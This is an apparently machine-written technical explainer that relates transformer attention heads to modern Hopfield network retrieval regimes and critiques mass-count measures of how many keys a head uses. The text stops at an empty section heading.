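# Classifying trained attention heads by Hopfield retrieval regime

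## Attention heads and the modern Hopfield network

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence, by repeatedly mixing information between them. Attention heads do this mixing. Each head compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and returns a weighted average of a set of value vectors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that this calculation has the same formula as one step of a modern Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory. According to the theory of these networks, repeated steps can lead to an average of all stored items, an average of a group of similar items, or a point close to a single item, depending on what the network stores. Researchers can use this theory to sort attention heads by how they use their keys.

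### What an attention head computes

The standard description of the head comes from the paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017). Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token by a vector. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, and so gives each token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys have the same length, written d_k. To produce its output for one token, the head takes that token's query q and does the following:

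1. It computes the dot product of q with every key. The product is large when the two vectors point the same way and are long.
2. It divides each product by √d_k, which gives a score s_i for key number i.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

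For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, this becomes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) V,

where the softmax acts on each row separately.

Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, their size matters as well as their order. For example, three keys with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by three raises the first weight to 0.95, while dividing the original scores by ten gives weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which is nearly a plain average. The factor that multiplies the query-key products before the softmax therefore controls how selective the head is. Physicists call this factor an inverse temperature and write it β. In a standard transformer, β is 1/√d_k.

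Vaswani and colleagues chose β = 1/√d_k to offset the growth of dot products with d_k. They suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and training stalls. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d_k. With d_k = 64, the standard deviation is 8, and dividing by √64 brings it back to 1. Training can produce queries and keys that don't fit this assumption, though. A head that learns queries twice as long has, in effect, doubled its β. Two heads with the same nominal β can therefore behave very differently, so a trained head's selectivity has to be measured.

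A transformer has many attention heads, arranged in layers. In the 2017 base model, each token's vector has 512 components, and each layer has eight heads, each with its own matrices and d_k = 64. A layer has several heads because a single head returns only one weighted average per token, and averaging blurs together information that the network may need to keep separate. The layer concatenates the eight outputs, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds it to the layer's input vectors. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately and passes the results to the next layer. Heads in the first layer compare vectors that represent little more than individual tokens and their positions, while heads in later layers compare vectors that already include a good deal of context from earlier layers.

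Three families of transformer differ in which keys a query can reach.

- BERT, the text model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented in *BERT*, attends in both directions, so each token's query meets the keys of the whole input.
- GPT-style models attend only backwards: a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and the softmax then gives that token a weight of zero.
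- Vision transformers attend over image patches, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, treated exactly like the tokens of a text.

The number of keys available to a query depends on the type of model. In BERT, every query in a given input has the same number. In a GPT-style model, the number grows along the text, because the first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on. In a vision transformer, the number depends on the image resolution and patch size. An image of H by W pixels, cut into squares of P by P, yields HW/P² patches. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches has 196 patches, plus one learned token whose final vector serves as the summary of the image.

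The smaller published versions of BERT and the vision transformer both have 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and vectors of 768 components, or 64 per head. Both therefore have a nominal β of 1/8.

### From Hopfield's memory to a continuous one

An associative memory recovers a whole item from a part of it. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of retrieving a full physics reference from only its second author and year. Hopfield's network consists of N units that are either on or off, with symmetric connections computed from the patterns to be stored. Every change of a unit lowers a quantity called the energy. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, compare this to a ball rolling downhill, where the partial item sets the starting point and the valley where the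 ball stops is the memory. Hopfield found that recall broke down beyond about 0.15N patterns. In simulations with 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable, but with fifteen, about half changed into states quite unlike the originals.

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, attributed the capacity limit to the energy falling too slowly as the state nears a memory, so that several memories contribute to it about equally and merge. In the original energy, each pattern contributes the square of its overlap with the current state. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power n, which makes a good match count for far more than many mediocre ones and raises the capacity to the order of Nⁿ⁻¹. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, used an exponential function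 instead. They proved that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with N, and that a single update of each unit is enough, with high probability, to repair a pattern in which a fixed fraction of the units is wrong. The network can store fewer patterns if it must repair a larger fraction of errors.

All these results concern units with two states, but the vectors inside a transformer have continuous components. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the results to continuous vectors.

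### The energy and the update

Let x_1, …, x_N be the stored patterns, now ordinary vectors of real numbers, and let them form the columns of a matrix X. The current state of the memory is a vector ξ of the same length. Its energy is

E = −lse(β, Xᵀξ) + ½ξᵀξ + constant.

The entries of Xᵀξ are the dot products of the state with each stored pattern. The log-sum-exp function, lse(β, z) = (1/β) ln Σ_i exp(βz_i), is a smooth approximation of the maximum and comes very close to the largest z_i when β is large. The first term therefore makes the energy low when the state lines up with at least one stored pattern. The second term makes the energy high when the state is long, which prevents the state from lowering its energy forever by growing. The constant keeps E from going below zero and does not affect where the minima lie.

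The network changes its state by the rule

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ).

The update rule follows from the energy. The gradient of lse(β, Xᵀξ) with respect to ξ is X softmax(βXᵀξ), so the gradient of E is ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ). Subtracting this gradient from ξ gives the update. The gradient is therefore zero exactly at the fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged.

A full gradient step can overshoot in general, but here it cannot raise the energy E. Because lse is convex, −lse never rises above its tangent. Replacing −lse in the energy with its tangent at the current state therefore gives a quadratic that equals E at that state and is at least as large as E everywhere else. The step moves to the minimum of this quadratic, X softmax(βXᵀξ), so the quadratic cannot increase. E cannot increase either, since it starts equal to the quadratic and ends no higher. Ramsauer and colleagues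 use this argument, known as the concave-convex procedure, to prove that under repeated updates the energy converges to its value at a stationary point, which may be a local minimum or a saddle.

The softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so after one update the state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, whatever its starting value.

### The match with attention

Getting from the memory update to the attention formula takes a change of names and some rearranging. Start from the update for one state:

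ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ).

Let the stored patterns be the keys of an attention head. Transformers keep keys as the rows of K, where the memory has them as columns of X, so X = Kᵀ:

ξ_new = Kᵀ softmax(βKξ).

Put a query q in place of the state, and 1/√d_k in place of β:

q_new = Kᵀ softmax(Kq/√d_k).

Transpose both sides, so that the query becomes a row as well:

q_newᵀ = softmax(qᵀKᵀ/√d_k) K.

Stack all the queries as the rows of Q:

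Q_new = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) K.

Finally, multiply on the right by a matrix W_V and write V for KW_V:

Q_new W_V = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) V.

The right-hand side is the formula of Vaswani and colleagues.

Everything before the last line is an exact identity for a head whose values are its keys, as Dehghani (2026) also stresses in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, a textbook chapter on the history of these models. The last line computes the values from the keys, whereas an ordinary transformer computes them from the layer's input with an independent matrix. An ordinary layer also performs the update only once, while a memory network would repeat it until the state settled. Both differences limit how literally attention can be described as retrieval. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) connects the two models differently, treating self-attention as a limiting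 case of a more general Hopfield network. It uses the general version to design a new attention layer that shares score information between layers.

In the Hopfield reading, the stored patterns are the keys of the current input, not facts the model learned in training. A sentence of 30 tokens gives each BERT head 30 stored patterns, which the next sentence replaces. Each of the 144 heads has its own set because it has its own key matrix. Training shapes the matrices that produce the keys, but how easy the keys are to tell apart depends on both the matrices and the text.

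Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point, and each gives its name to a regime:

- In global averaging, repeated updates end near the mean of all stored patterns.
- In a metastable state, they end near the mean of a subset of patterns that resemble one another.
- In single-pattern retrieval, they end close to one stored pattern.

Which of these occurs depends on how well separated the patterns are, relative to β.

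The same paper applied the idea to pretrained BERT models. It counted how many keys each head needed to gather most of its attention weight, and reported that heads in the first layers mostly average over very many keys, while heads in higher layers mostly average over smaller groups. It suggested that plain averaging might replace the broadest heads. If that is right, engineers could use this count, which is easy to compute from the attention weights alone, to identify which heads are doing something elaborate.

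How far the suggestion can be trusted depends on three questions. The first is how the regimes vary with depth, and whether the pattern in BERT is the same in models that attend only backwards or over image patches. The second is whether the keys of real models meet the conditions under which the theory predicts each regime, since its guarantees for single-pattern retrieval assume well-separated patterns. The third is whether a head's regime predicts how much worse the model performs under ablation, when an experimenter removes the head or replaces its output.

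## The three regimes and the conditions that produce them

The result of repeated updates depends on which fixed points exist and which are stable. A fixed point is stable if a state that starts slightly away from it moves back. Ramsauer and colleagues use the Jacobian of the update to determine both existence and stability. Their conditions for the three regimes describe different ways for this matrix to be small.

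### The Jacobian as a measure of spread

Write f(ξ) = X softmax(βXᵀξ) for the update and p for the softmax weights. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of f: if the state moves by a small vector δ, the updated state moves by about Jδ. Differentiating the softmax gives

J = β X(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Xᵀ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the weights on its diagonal. Everything after β is a covariance matrix. Suppose someone draws a stored pattern at random, with probability p_i of drawing x_i. The average draw is Σp_i x_i, which is the updated state, and the covariance of the draws is X(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Xᵀ. Therefore

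J = β Var_p[x].

Each eigenvalue of J is β times the variance of the patterns along its eigenvector, with the attention weights as probabilities. Near a fixed point, an update multiplies a small displacement along that eigenvector by the eigenvalue, so the displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Variances are never negative, so the state approaches a stable fixed point without oscillating. The energy E has gradient ξ − f(ξ) and therefore Hessian I − J, so a fixed point is a local minimum of E if every eigenvalue of J is below 1.

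At a stable fixed point, the weighted standard deviation of the patterns must be below 1/√β in every direction. This can happen because all the patterns lie close together, the weight falls on a tight group, or one pattern has nearly all of it.

These statements apply to a known fixed point. To prove that one exists, Ramsauer and colleagues use Banach's fixed-point theorem. If the update maps a closed region into itself and shrinks the distance between any two states in it by at least a fixed factor, the region contains exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates from anywhere in the region converge to it. Each condition below identifies such a region.

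### Global averaging

Let m be the mean of all N patterns, and let m_max be the largest distance of any pattern from m. The update has a single fixed point if

β m_max² < 1.

For any set of weights, the variance in any one direction is at most the weighted average of the squared distances from the weighted mean. Measuring the distances from m instead cannot lower that average, because the weighted mean minimises it. No distance from m exceeds m_max, so no eigenvalue of J exceeds β m_max². This bound holds for every query, so the region in Banach's theorem is the whole space.

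The condition guarantees a single fixed point, m*, but m* need not be very close to m. Ramsauer and colleagues show that the largest weight at m* is at most (1/N)exp(2β m_max‖m*‖). The weights are therefore nearly equal when the exponent is small, which is easiest to achieve if the patterns are centred near zero. If their mean is exactly zero, the mean is the fixed point, because the zero vector has the same dot product with every pattern and so gives each a weight of 1/N.

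### Metastable states

Now suppose that l of the N patterns resemble one another. Let m be the mean of this group, m_max the largest distance of a group member from m, and M the length of the longest of all N patterns. The separation of the group's centre from the other patterns is

Δ_m = mᵀm − max mᵀx_j,

with the maximum taken over the patterns outside the group. After a small simplification, the condition has two parts:

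β m_max² < 1,

Δ_m ≥ 2M/(β m_max) + (1/β) ln[4β(N − l)M²/(1 − β m_max²)].

If both hold, there is a fixed point within a distance 1/(β m_max) of m, and every state within that distance converges to it.

The inequality on m_max applies the global-averaging condition to the group alone and keeps the group from breaking up. The inequality on Δ_m limits how much weight leaks to other patterns. If a share ε of the weight falls outside the group, the largest eigenvalue of J can be as high as β(m_max² + 2ε(2 − ε)M²). Even a small leak can matter because the outside patterns may be far away. The leak shrinks exponentially with the gap between the state's dot product with m and its largest dot product with an outside pattern. The logarithmic term is the gap needed to make the leak harmless. The term 2M/(β m_max) adds a margin because a state at the edge of the region can have a smaller gap than m.

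### Single-pattern retrieval

For a single pattern x_i, the relevant quantity is its separation, Δ_i = x_iᵀx_i − max x_iᵀx_j, with the maximum taken over all other patterns. The condition is

Δ_i ≥ 2/(βN) + (1/β) ln(2(N − 1)NβM²).

It guarantees a fixed point within a distance 1/(βNM) of x_i, which attracts every state in that ball.

The formula follows from the Jacobian in a few steps:

1. Suppose the state's product with x_i exceeds its product with every other pattern by at least c. Each other pattern then has a weight of at most exp(−βc), so together they have at most ε = (N − 1)exp(−βc).
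2. With so little weight on the other patterns, the covariance is small. Ramsauer and colleagues bound the largest eigenvalue of J by 2βNM²ε.
3. This bound is at most 1 if c ≥ (1/β) ln(2(N − 1)NβM²).
4. A state in the ball is not exactly at x_i, so c can be smaller than Δ_i, by up to 2/(βN). Adding this margin gives the condition.

The threshold falls towards zero as β grows, so any pattern with a positive separation meets the condition at a large enough β, while a pattern with a negative separation never does. The separation is negative when x_i has a larger dot product with some other pattern than with itself, for example because the other pattern points in a similar direction and is longer. The number of patterns matters much less, since doubling N raises the threshold by only about 1.4/β. This weak dependence is also why the number of random patterns on a sphere that can be stored grows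 exponentially with their dimension.

### An example with three keys

In an example with keys a = (2, 0.2), b = (2, −0.2) and c = (−2, 0), a and b nearly coincide and c points the opposite way. The largest squared norm is M² = 4.04.

The mean of the keys is (0.67, 0), and the farthest key, c, is 2.67 away from it. When β = 0.1, β m_max² = 0.71, so there is only one fixed point. By symmetry it lies on the horizontal axis, where a and b get equal weights. A state (u, 0) is fixed if u = 2 tanh(2βu + ½ ln 2), which gives u = 0.99. The weights there are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.25. The fixed point is to the right of the mean because a and b outnumber c, and moving towards them raises their scores.

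At **β = 10**, the global condition fails badly. For the pair a and b, the mean is (2, 0) and m_max is 0.2, so β m_max² = 0.4. The separation of the centre from c is 4 − (−4) = 8, and the condition for a metastable state requires only 2.57. The pair therefore has a metastable state, which gives a and b half the weight each and c about 10⁻³⁵. A query placed exactly on a first gets weights of 0.69 on a and 0.31 on b. Further updates even out the weights, and each update reduces the distance from (2, 0) by a factor of about 2.5.

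**At β = 200**, the single-pattern condition requires a separation of 0.049. Pattern a has a separation of 4.04 − 3.96 = 0.08, so it has its own fixed point, and so does b. A query placed on a gives b a weight of about 10⁻⁷.

| β | Stable fixed points | Weights on a, b, c | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.99, 0) | 0.37, 0.37, 0.25 | Global averaging: 0.71 < 1 |
| 10 | (2, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Metastable state: 8 ≥ 2.57 |
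| 10 | (−2, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | Single pattern: 8 ≥ 0.69 |
| 200 | Very close to a, b and c | 1 on one key | Single pattern: 0.08 ≥ 0.049 for a and b |

The table has two rows for β = 10 because c, which is far from the other keys, already has its own fixed point. With the same keys and β, a query on the right ends at the average of a pair of keys, while a query on the left retrieves a single key. The regime therefore depends on both the query and the keys, so a label for a whole head has to summarise many queries.

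### Sufficient, but not necessary

This example is simple enough to calculate where the fixed points actually change. At (2, 0), where a and b each get half the weight, the vertical variance is 0.04. The corresponding eigenvalue of J is 0.04β, which reaches 1 at β = 25. Above this value, the midpoint is unstable and two new fixed points move away from it, one towards each key. At β = 26, they are at heights of about ±0.07 and split the weight 0.67 to 0.33. At β = 50, the split is 0.98 to 0.02.

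The single-pattern condition for a first holds, among whole numbers, at β = 117. Over most of the range between 25 and 117, the network retrieves a or b individually even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound in step 2 is loose because it depends only on the length of the keys and not on how close a and b are. If a share ε of the weight moves from a to b, the variance is at most 0.16ε, while the bound gives about 24ε.

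There is also a gap at low β, because the global condition fails from β = 0.14 but a second fixed point, on the side of c, appears only at about β = 0.43. By then the original fixed point has moved from (0.99, 0) to (1.93, 0), where c has less than 2% of the weight. An average over all three keys has gradually become an average over two, without any fixed point splitting or disappearing. The boundary between global averaging and a metastable state is therefore partly a matter of convention here, unlike the boundary at β = 25, where the fixed point splits. The metastable condition holds from about β = 3 to just below 25, so its upper limit is exact in this example.

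Another useful test case is a set of mutually orthogonal keys of equal length M, for which the next weights depend only on the current weights and βM². *Exploring the Temperature-Dependent Phase Transition in Modern Hopfield Networks* (2023) studies an update of this form. Equal weights are always a fixed point, and the paper solves numerically for the critical inverse temperature at each number of patterns. With 100 keys, fixed points dominated by one key appear at βM² ≈ 7.5, while the sufficient condition guarantees them only from about 12.4. The plain average stays stable until βM² = 100, because the variance under equal weights is only M²/100 in any direction. Both global averaging and single-pattern retrieval are therefore possible across a more than tenfold range of β, and which one occurs depends on the query.

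*A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks* (2026) derives criteria for when fixed points are stable and when they split. The criteria cover a wider family of networks and general statistics of the stored patterns. They locate the actual transitions, which can be far from the boundaries given by the sufficient conditions.

### Random patterns and the word "metastable"

The metastable regime depends on the patterns forming groups. Ota and Taki (2026), in *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, analysed the same energy for ungrouped patterns. They use e^(αd) patterns, each with d independent Gaussian components, so α measures how crowded the memory is. They write λ for β, the factor that controls the sharpness of attention. The state is also subject to thermal noise, whose temperature is separate from λ.

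Without noise, a typical pattern remains retrievable up to α = λ − λ²/2 if λ is at most 1, and up to α = 1/2 if λ is larger. When attention is soft (λ below 1), retrieval fails because an enormous number of slightly similar patterns together take weight from the target, so sharper attention helps. When attention is sharp (λ above 1), retrieval fails because a single competitor's product with the target is as large as the target's product with itself. Raising λ multiplies both products equally, so it doesn't help, just as raising β doesn't help a pattern with a negative Δ_i. For d = 64, the limit of α = 1/2 corresponds to about 8 × 10¹³ patterns, which is far more keys than any head processes, so if a real head fails to separate its keys, the more likely cause is that the keys resemble one another.

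With noise, Ota and Taki find three phases. In the paramagnetic phase, attention is dispersed over many patterns. In the condensed phase, it concentrates on one of exponentially many candidates, and in the frozen phase, on one of the few longest patterns. A state that puts part of its attention on a typical pattern and disperses the rest is not stable at any temperature, and is a barrier between dispersed attention and retrieval. An intermediate regime like that of Ramsauer and colleagues therefore needs structured keys, such as the near-duplicates a and b.

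The two papers also use "metastable" differently. In physics, a metastable state withstands small disturbances but does not have the lowest energy. Ota and Taki use the word in this sense for the retrieval of a typical pattern, because retrieving an unusually long pattern gives a lower energy. Ramsauer and colleagues use it for a fixed point near the average of a group, which may well have the lowest energy. In the three-key example at β = 10, the energy is −2.07 at the average of the pair and −2.00 at c, leaving out the shared constant. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) and *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) use the word in a third sense, for clusters of tokens that persist through many layers before slowly merging.

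### Attention over noisy examples

Keys with groups are the subject of Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*. The groups consist of imperfect copies of hidden originals, called archetypes, and the question is whether attention recovers an archetype or merely one of its copies. Several symbols change meaning:

- N is the number of components of each vector, no longer the number of keys.
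- K is the number of archetypes, which are random vectors of +1s and −1s.
- M is the number of noisy examples of each archetype, no longer a length. The keys are all KM examples, without labels.
- r is the quality of the examples. Each component of an example agrees with its archetype with probability (1 + r)/2, so r = 1 means a perfect copy and r near 0 means almost pure noise.

As before, β multiplies the dot products. The query is a fresh example of one archetype, of the same quality r. The network applies one softmax update and then replaces each component of the result by its sign. Alemanno derives three regimes, in order of increasing β:

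- In the crosstalk regime, the weight is spread over examples of all the archetypes, and the wrong ones drown out the right one.
- In the prototype regime, the examples of the right archetype dominate the result and share their weight fairly evenly. Their independent errors largely cancel, so the output resembles an archetype that the network never stored.
- In the memorization regime, nearly all the weight falls on the example closest to the query, and the network returns that example with its errors.

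The prototype regime begins at about β = ln[(K − 1)(1 + ρ)/ρ]/(2Nr²). Here ρ = (1 − r²)/(Mr²), which is large when the examples are few or poor. The regime ends at about

β√(N(1 − r²)) ≈ √(2 ln M).

The left-hand side is the standard deviation of the scores within one archetype's group. For a given query, these M scores behave like independent Gaussian numbers around a common mean. Their exponentials determine the weights, as in the random energy model, Bernard Derrida's simple model of a disordered magnet. While the scores vary little, the many middling examples together outweigh the few best ones. The best of M Gaussian scores lies about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the mean. Once the standard deviation reaches √(2 ln M), the top few scores dominate the sum.

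With N = 1000, K = 100, M = 16 and r = 0.49, the prototype regime runs from about β = 0.013 to 0.085. In simulations at these settings, the overlap between output and archetype (1 for a perfect match) peaked at 0.92, while a majority vote among the 16 examples would reach 0.975. At high β the overlap fell to 0.53, only slightly better than a single example. The transition is gradual, since at the formula's upper limit the weight is still spread over the equivalent of three or four examples, and the output matches the nearest one only when β reaches about 2.3 times that limit.

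These regimes roughly parallel global averaging, metastable states and single-pattern retrieval, but they describe the result of one update, which can differ from the fixed point that repeated updates would reach. In simulations with N = 4000, K = 800, M = 16 and β = 0.012, Alemanno found that repeated updates recovered the archetype only when ρ was below about 0.06 (r above about 0.7). With noisier examples, the first update could still land nearer the archetype than any single example, but further updates led to a stored example. Classifying by the first output would then put the network in the prototype regime, while classifying by the fixed point would put it in single-pattern retrieval. An ordinary attention head performs only one update, so classifying by the first output is closer to what the head does.

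The boundary is even less clear with natural data. Alemanno repeated the analysis with images of handwritten digits and of clothing, using 256 examples per class as keys. Classification was most accurate at more than twice the β where the prototype regime should end, with the weight on roughly three images for digits and ten for clothing. The classes contain subgroups, such as different ways of writing the same digit, and averaging a few close neighbours works better than averaging the whole class. Whether such a head is averaging a group or retrieving individual items depends on the level of grouping considered.

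Alemanno also trained a small attention head, including its keys and β, to reconstruct examples from corrupted copies. The keys ended up close to the training examples. The learned β was between 0.55 and 2.0 times the upper limit of the prototype regime, and exceeded that limit on 12 of 21 datasets. Training thus left this head near the transition, where small differences in β or the keys can change its label. Applying the formula to a full transformer would take more work, because learned query and key matrices change the scores and it is not yet clear what should then replace √(N(1 − r²)).

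## Measuring how many keys a head uses

Ramsauer and colleagues sorted trained heads by the number of keys each one uses, which can be measured in ordinary runs of the model. Finding a head's fixed points would require repeating the update for every query until the state settled.

### From counts to classes

The procedure for one head is as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of sequences and record the head's attention weights for every query.
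2. For each query, sort the weights from largest to smallest and add them up until the sum reaches 0.90. The number of keys this takes is the mass count, k. For example, weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 give k = 4, because the first three add up to only 0.88.
3. Pool the counts from all the sequences and take their median.
4. Compare the median with N, the number of tokens in a sequence, and assign a class.

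| Class | Median mass count | At N = 512 | Reading in the Hopfield theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Above N/2 | Above 256 | Very large metastable state, or global averaging |
| II | Above N/8, up to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Large metastable state |
| III | Above N/32, up to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Medium metastable state |
| IV | N/32 or less | 1 to 16 | Small metastable state, or single-pattern retrieval |

At N = 512 the count is at most 461, which it reaches when all 512 weights are equal. For a smaller BERT model with sequences of 128 tokens, Ramsauer and colleagues divided the cut-offs by four, to 64, 16 and 4.

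The theory has three kinds of fixed point, but the number of keys is a single scale with no natural breaks. A count of 400 could come from global averaging with slightly uneven weights or from a metastable state of a very large group. A count of 3 could come from a small group or from a single pattern whose neighbours get a little weight. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore divided the scale into four sizes of metastable state, with global averaging at the broad end and single-pattern retrieval at the narrow end. (Their main text pairs class IV, the narrowest, with the letter it uses for metastable states, but the figure caption says "close to a single pattern", which is clearly the intended meaning.) The cut-offs are a factor of four apart and do not follow from the conditions for the three regimes.

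Class IV therefore includes much more than single-pattern retrieval. At N = 512, a head that averages 17 keys equally gives each about 6% of the weight, but its mass count is 16, so it belongs to class IV. A count of 1 means that one key has at least 90% of the weight.

### Other ways to count

There are several other measures of how widely a query spreads its weights p_1, …, p_N:

- The entropy count is exp(H), where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i is the Shannon entropy of the weights in nats.
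- The participation ratio is 1/Σ p_i².
- The largest weight is simply the maximum of the p_i. Its reciprocal is a kind of count too.

If m keys share all the weight equally, the entropy count and the participation ratio both equal m, the largest weight is 1/m, and the mass count is 0.9m, rounded up. When the weights are unequal, the participation ratio depends mainly on the few largest, because squaring a small weight makes it almost negligible. The entropy count gives small weights more influence. The participation ratio is always at least the reciprocal of the largest weight and at most the entropy count. The mass count can be above or below all three.

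Alemanno used the participation ratio to count how many examples of the right archetype share the weight. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses its logarithm, the Rényi entropy of order 2, to describe individual heads. Alemanno uses "attention entropy" for a noise-to-signal ratio, while in most papers the term means H.

The measures can disagree badly. Suppose N = 512 and a query gives half its weight to one key and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 511, about 0.00098 each.

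- **Mass count.** The favoured key supplies 0.50, so the others must supply 0.40. This takes 409 of them, for a total of 410, which is in class I.
- **Entropy count.** H = ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 1022 = 3.81, and exp(3.81) is about 45. With the same cut-offs, that is class III.
- **Participation ratio.** Σp² = 0.25 + 0.25/511, so the ratio is about 4, in class IV.

The same weights therefore belong to the broadest class, a middle class or the narrowest, depending on the measure. The best description of the head depends on its values. If the values are independent random vectors of equal length, the 511 small contributions nearly cancel and the favoured key accounts for more than 99% of the output's expected squared length, so the head is narrow for practical purposes.

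Real values cancel less completely. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that the values of different tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. At that similarity, the mean of 511 values of equal length is still about 45% as long as a single value. The broad half of the weight would then contribute considerably, so calling the head simply narrow would be misleading.

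Such large disagreements may not be typical. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) computed the entropy and the mass count, as a share of all keys, for queries in a video-generating transformer. In the four groups of heads it profiled, the logarithm of the count rose almost linearly with entropy, with R² between 0.940 and 0.966. For heads like these, the two measures would give much the same ranking. The risk of disagreement is greatest for heads that combine one strongly favoured key with a long, even tail.

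### The choice of 0.90

For a head of that kind, a small change in the weights can change the mass count a lot. In the table, N is fixed at 512, the other keys split the remaining weight evenly, and only the favoured key's share varies.

| Weight on favoured key | Mass count | Class | Entropy count | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (all equal) | 461 | I | 512 | 512 |
| 0.50 | 410 | I | 45 | 4.0 |
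| 0.80 | 257 | I | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.85 | 172 | II | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.89 | 48 | III | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 1 | IV | 2.6 | 1.2 |

A head with 80% of its weight on one key is still in class I, the class that Ramsauer and colleagues suggested replacing with plain averaging. As the weight on that key rises from 80% to 90%, the head passes through all four classes, but its participation ratio hardly changes.

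Changing the threshold has a similar effect. For the half-and-half weights, the count is 1 at a threshold of 0.50, 53 at 0.55, 104 at 0.60 and 257 at 0.75, so the head can fall in any class depending on the threshold. The class can also change when the weights fall off more gradually. If they are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/512, the count is 17 at a threshold of 0.50 (class III), 131 at 0.80 (class II) and 259 at 0.90 (class I).

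For other weight distributions, the class depends much less on the threshold. Equal weights give class I at any threshold above 0.50. If each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 only doubles the number of keys counted, and the class often stays the same because the cut-offs between classes are a factor of four apart. A threshold of 0.90 is therefore a reasonable convention for heads whose weights fall off quickly, but for heads with long tails, the choice of threshold largely determines the class.

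One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to fix the number of keys and report how much weight they hold. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports C(n), the total weight of the n most-attended positions, alongside entropy. In the half-and-half example, C(1) is 0.50, C(16) is 0.51 and C(256) is 0.75. Together, these values show both the favoured key and the long tail, which no single count can do. The paper cautions that low entropy does not establish that the attended positions are relevant. The same is true of a low mass count.

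### Heads that vary from token to token

The median reduces the counts from thousands of queries to one number. This works well if most of the counts are similar, but a head may use few keys on some tokens and many on others. Suppose a head uses 3 keys on 55% of tokens and 400 keys on the other 45%. Its median is 3, so it goes into class IV. On a different sample of text, with the percentages reversed, the median is 400 and the same head goes into class I. Using the mean instead doesn't help, because the mean in the original sample is about 182, which puts the head in class II even though no query uses close to 182 keys.

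Variation this large does occur. *Token Radius Attention* found that the share of keys needed to reach a given mass differed by orders of magnitude among tokens in the same layer and head. In language models, *QASparse* (2026) found that even neighbouring queries can need substantially different numbers of keys to cover 90% of the weight. *Tactic* (2025) found that how concentrated a head is depends strongly on the query token. All three papers aim to speed up attention by skipping keys with little weight, so a fixed limit on keys per head would make their methods less accurate or slower.

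A head's breadth can also vary from one input to another. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided heads into "rigid" ones, whose entropy stays below 10⁻⁵ throughout an input, and "dynamic" ones, whose entropy fluctuates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another. Their entropies are approximate because, to save computation, they replaced each segment of the text with the largest and smallest components of its vectors and calculated attention between the segments. Near-zero entropy therefore means that one segment receives almost all the attention, but that segment may contain many keys. The result is good evidence that a head's breadth depends on the input, but the entropies can't be converted directly into mass counts.

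Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, found more stability in a model that passes a text through the same five blocks six times. Its 100 heads mostly kept the same behavior from one pass to the next. The sharpest had an entropy of 0.30 nats, equivalent to 1.3 keys, and put 88% of its weight on the preceding token. A head with such a simple positional role should vary little with the text. But the comparison uses averages over the same text at successive passes, so it doesn't show how much the heads vary between tokens or between texts.

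Ramsauer and colleagues plotted the full distribution of counts for each head beside its median, so their figure shows which heads have a wide spread. The class label alone loses this information. Reporting the percentage of queries in each class would preserve most of it. The example head would then be 55% class IV and 45% class I.

The result also depends on which queries are measured. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* uses only the queries that predict the first three tokens of a reference answer, because it studies how models find answers in long texts. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads* averages separately over the question, the reasoning and the answer. A median over every token in a text could differ greatly from either result, since most tokens do not require a long search.

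### Cut-offs that grow with the sequence

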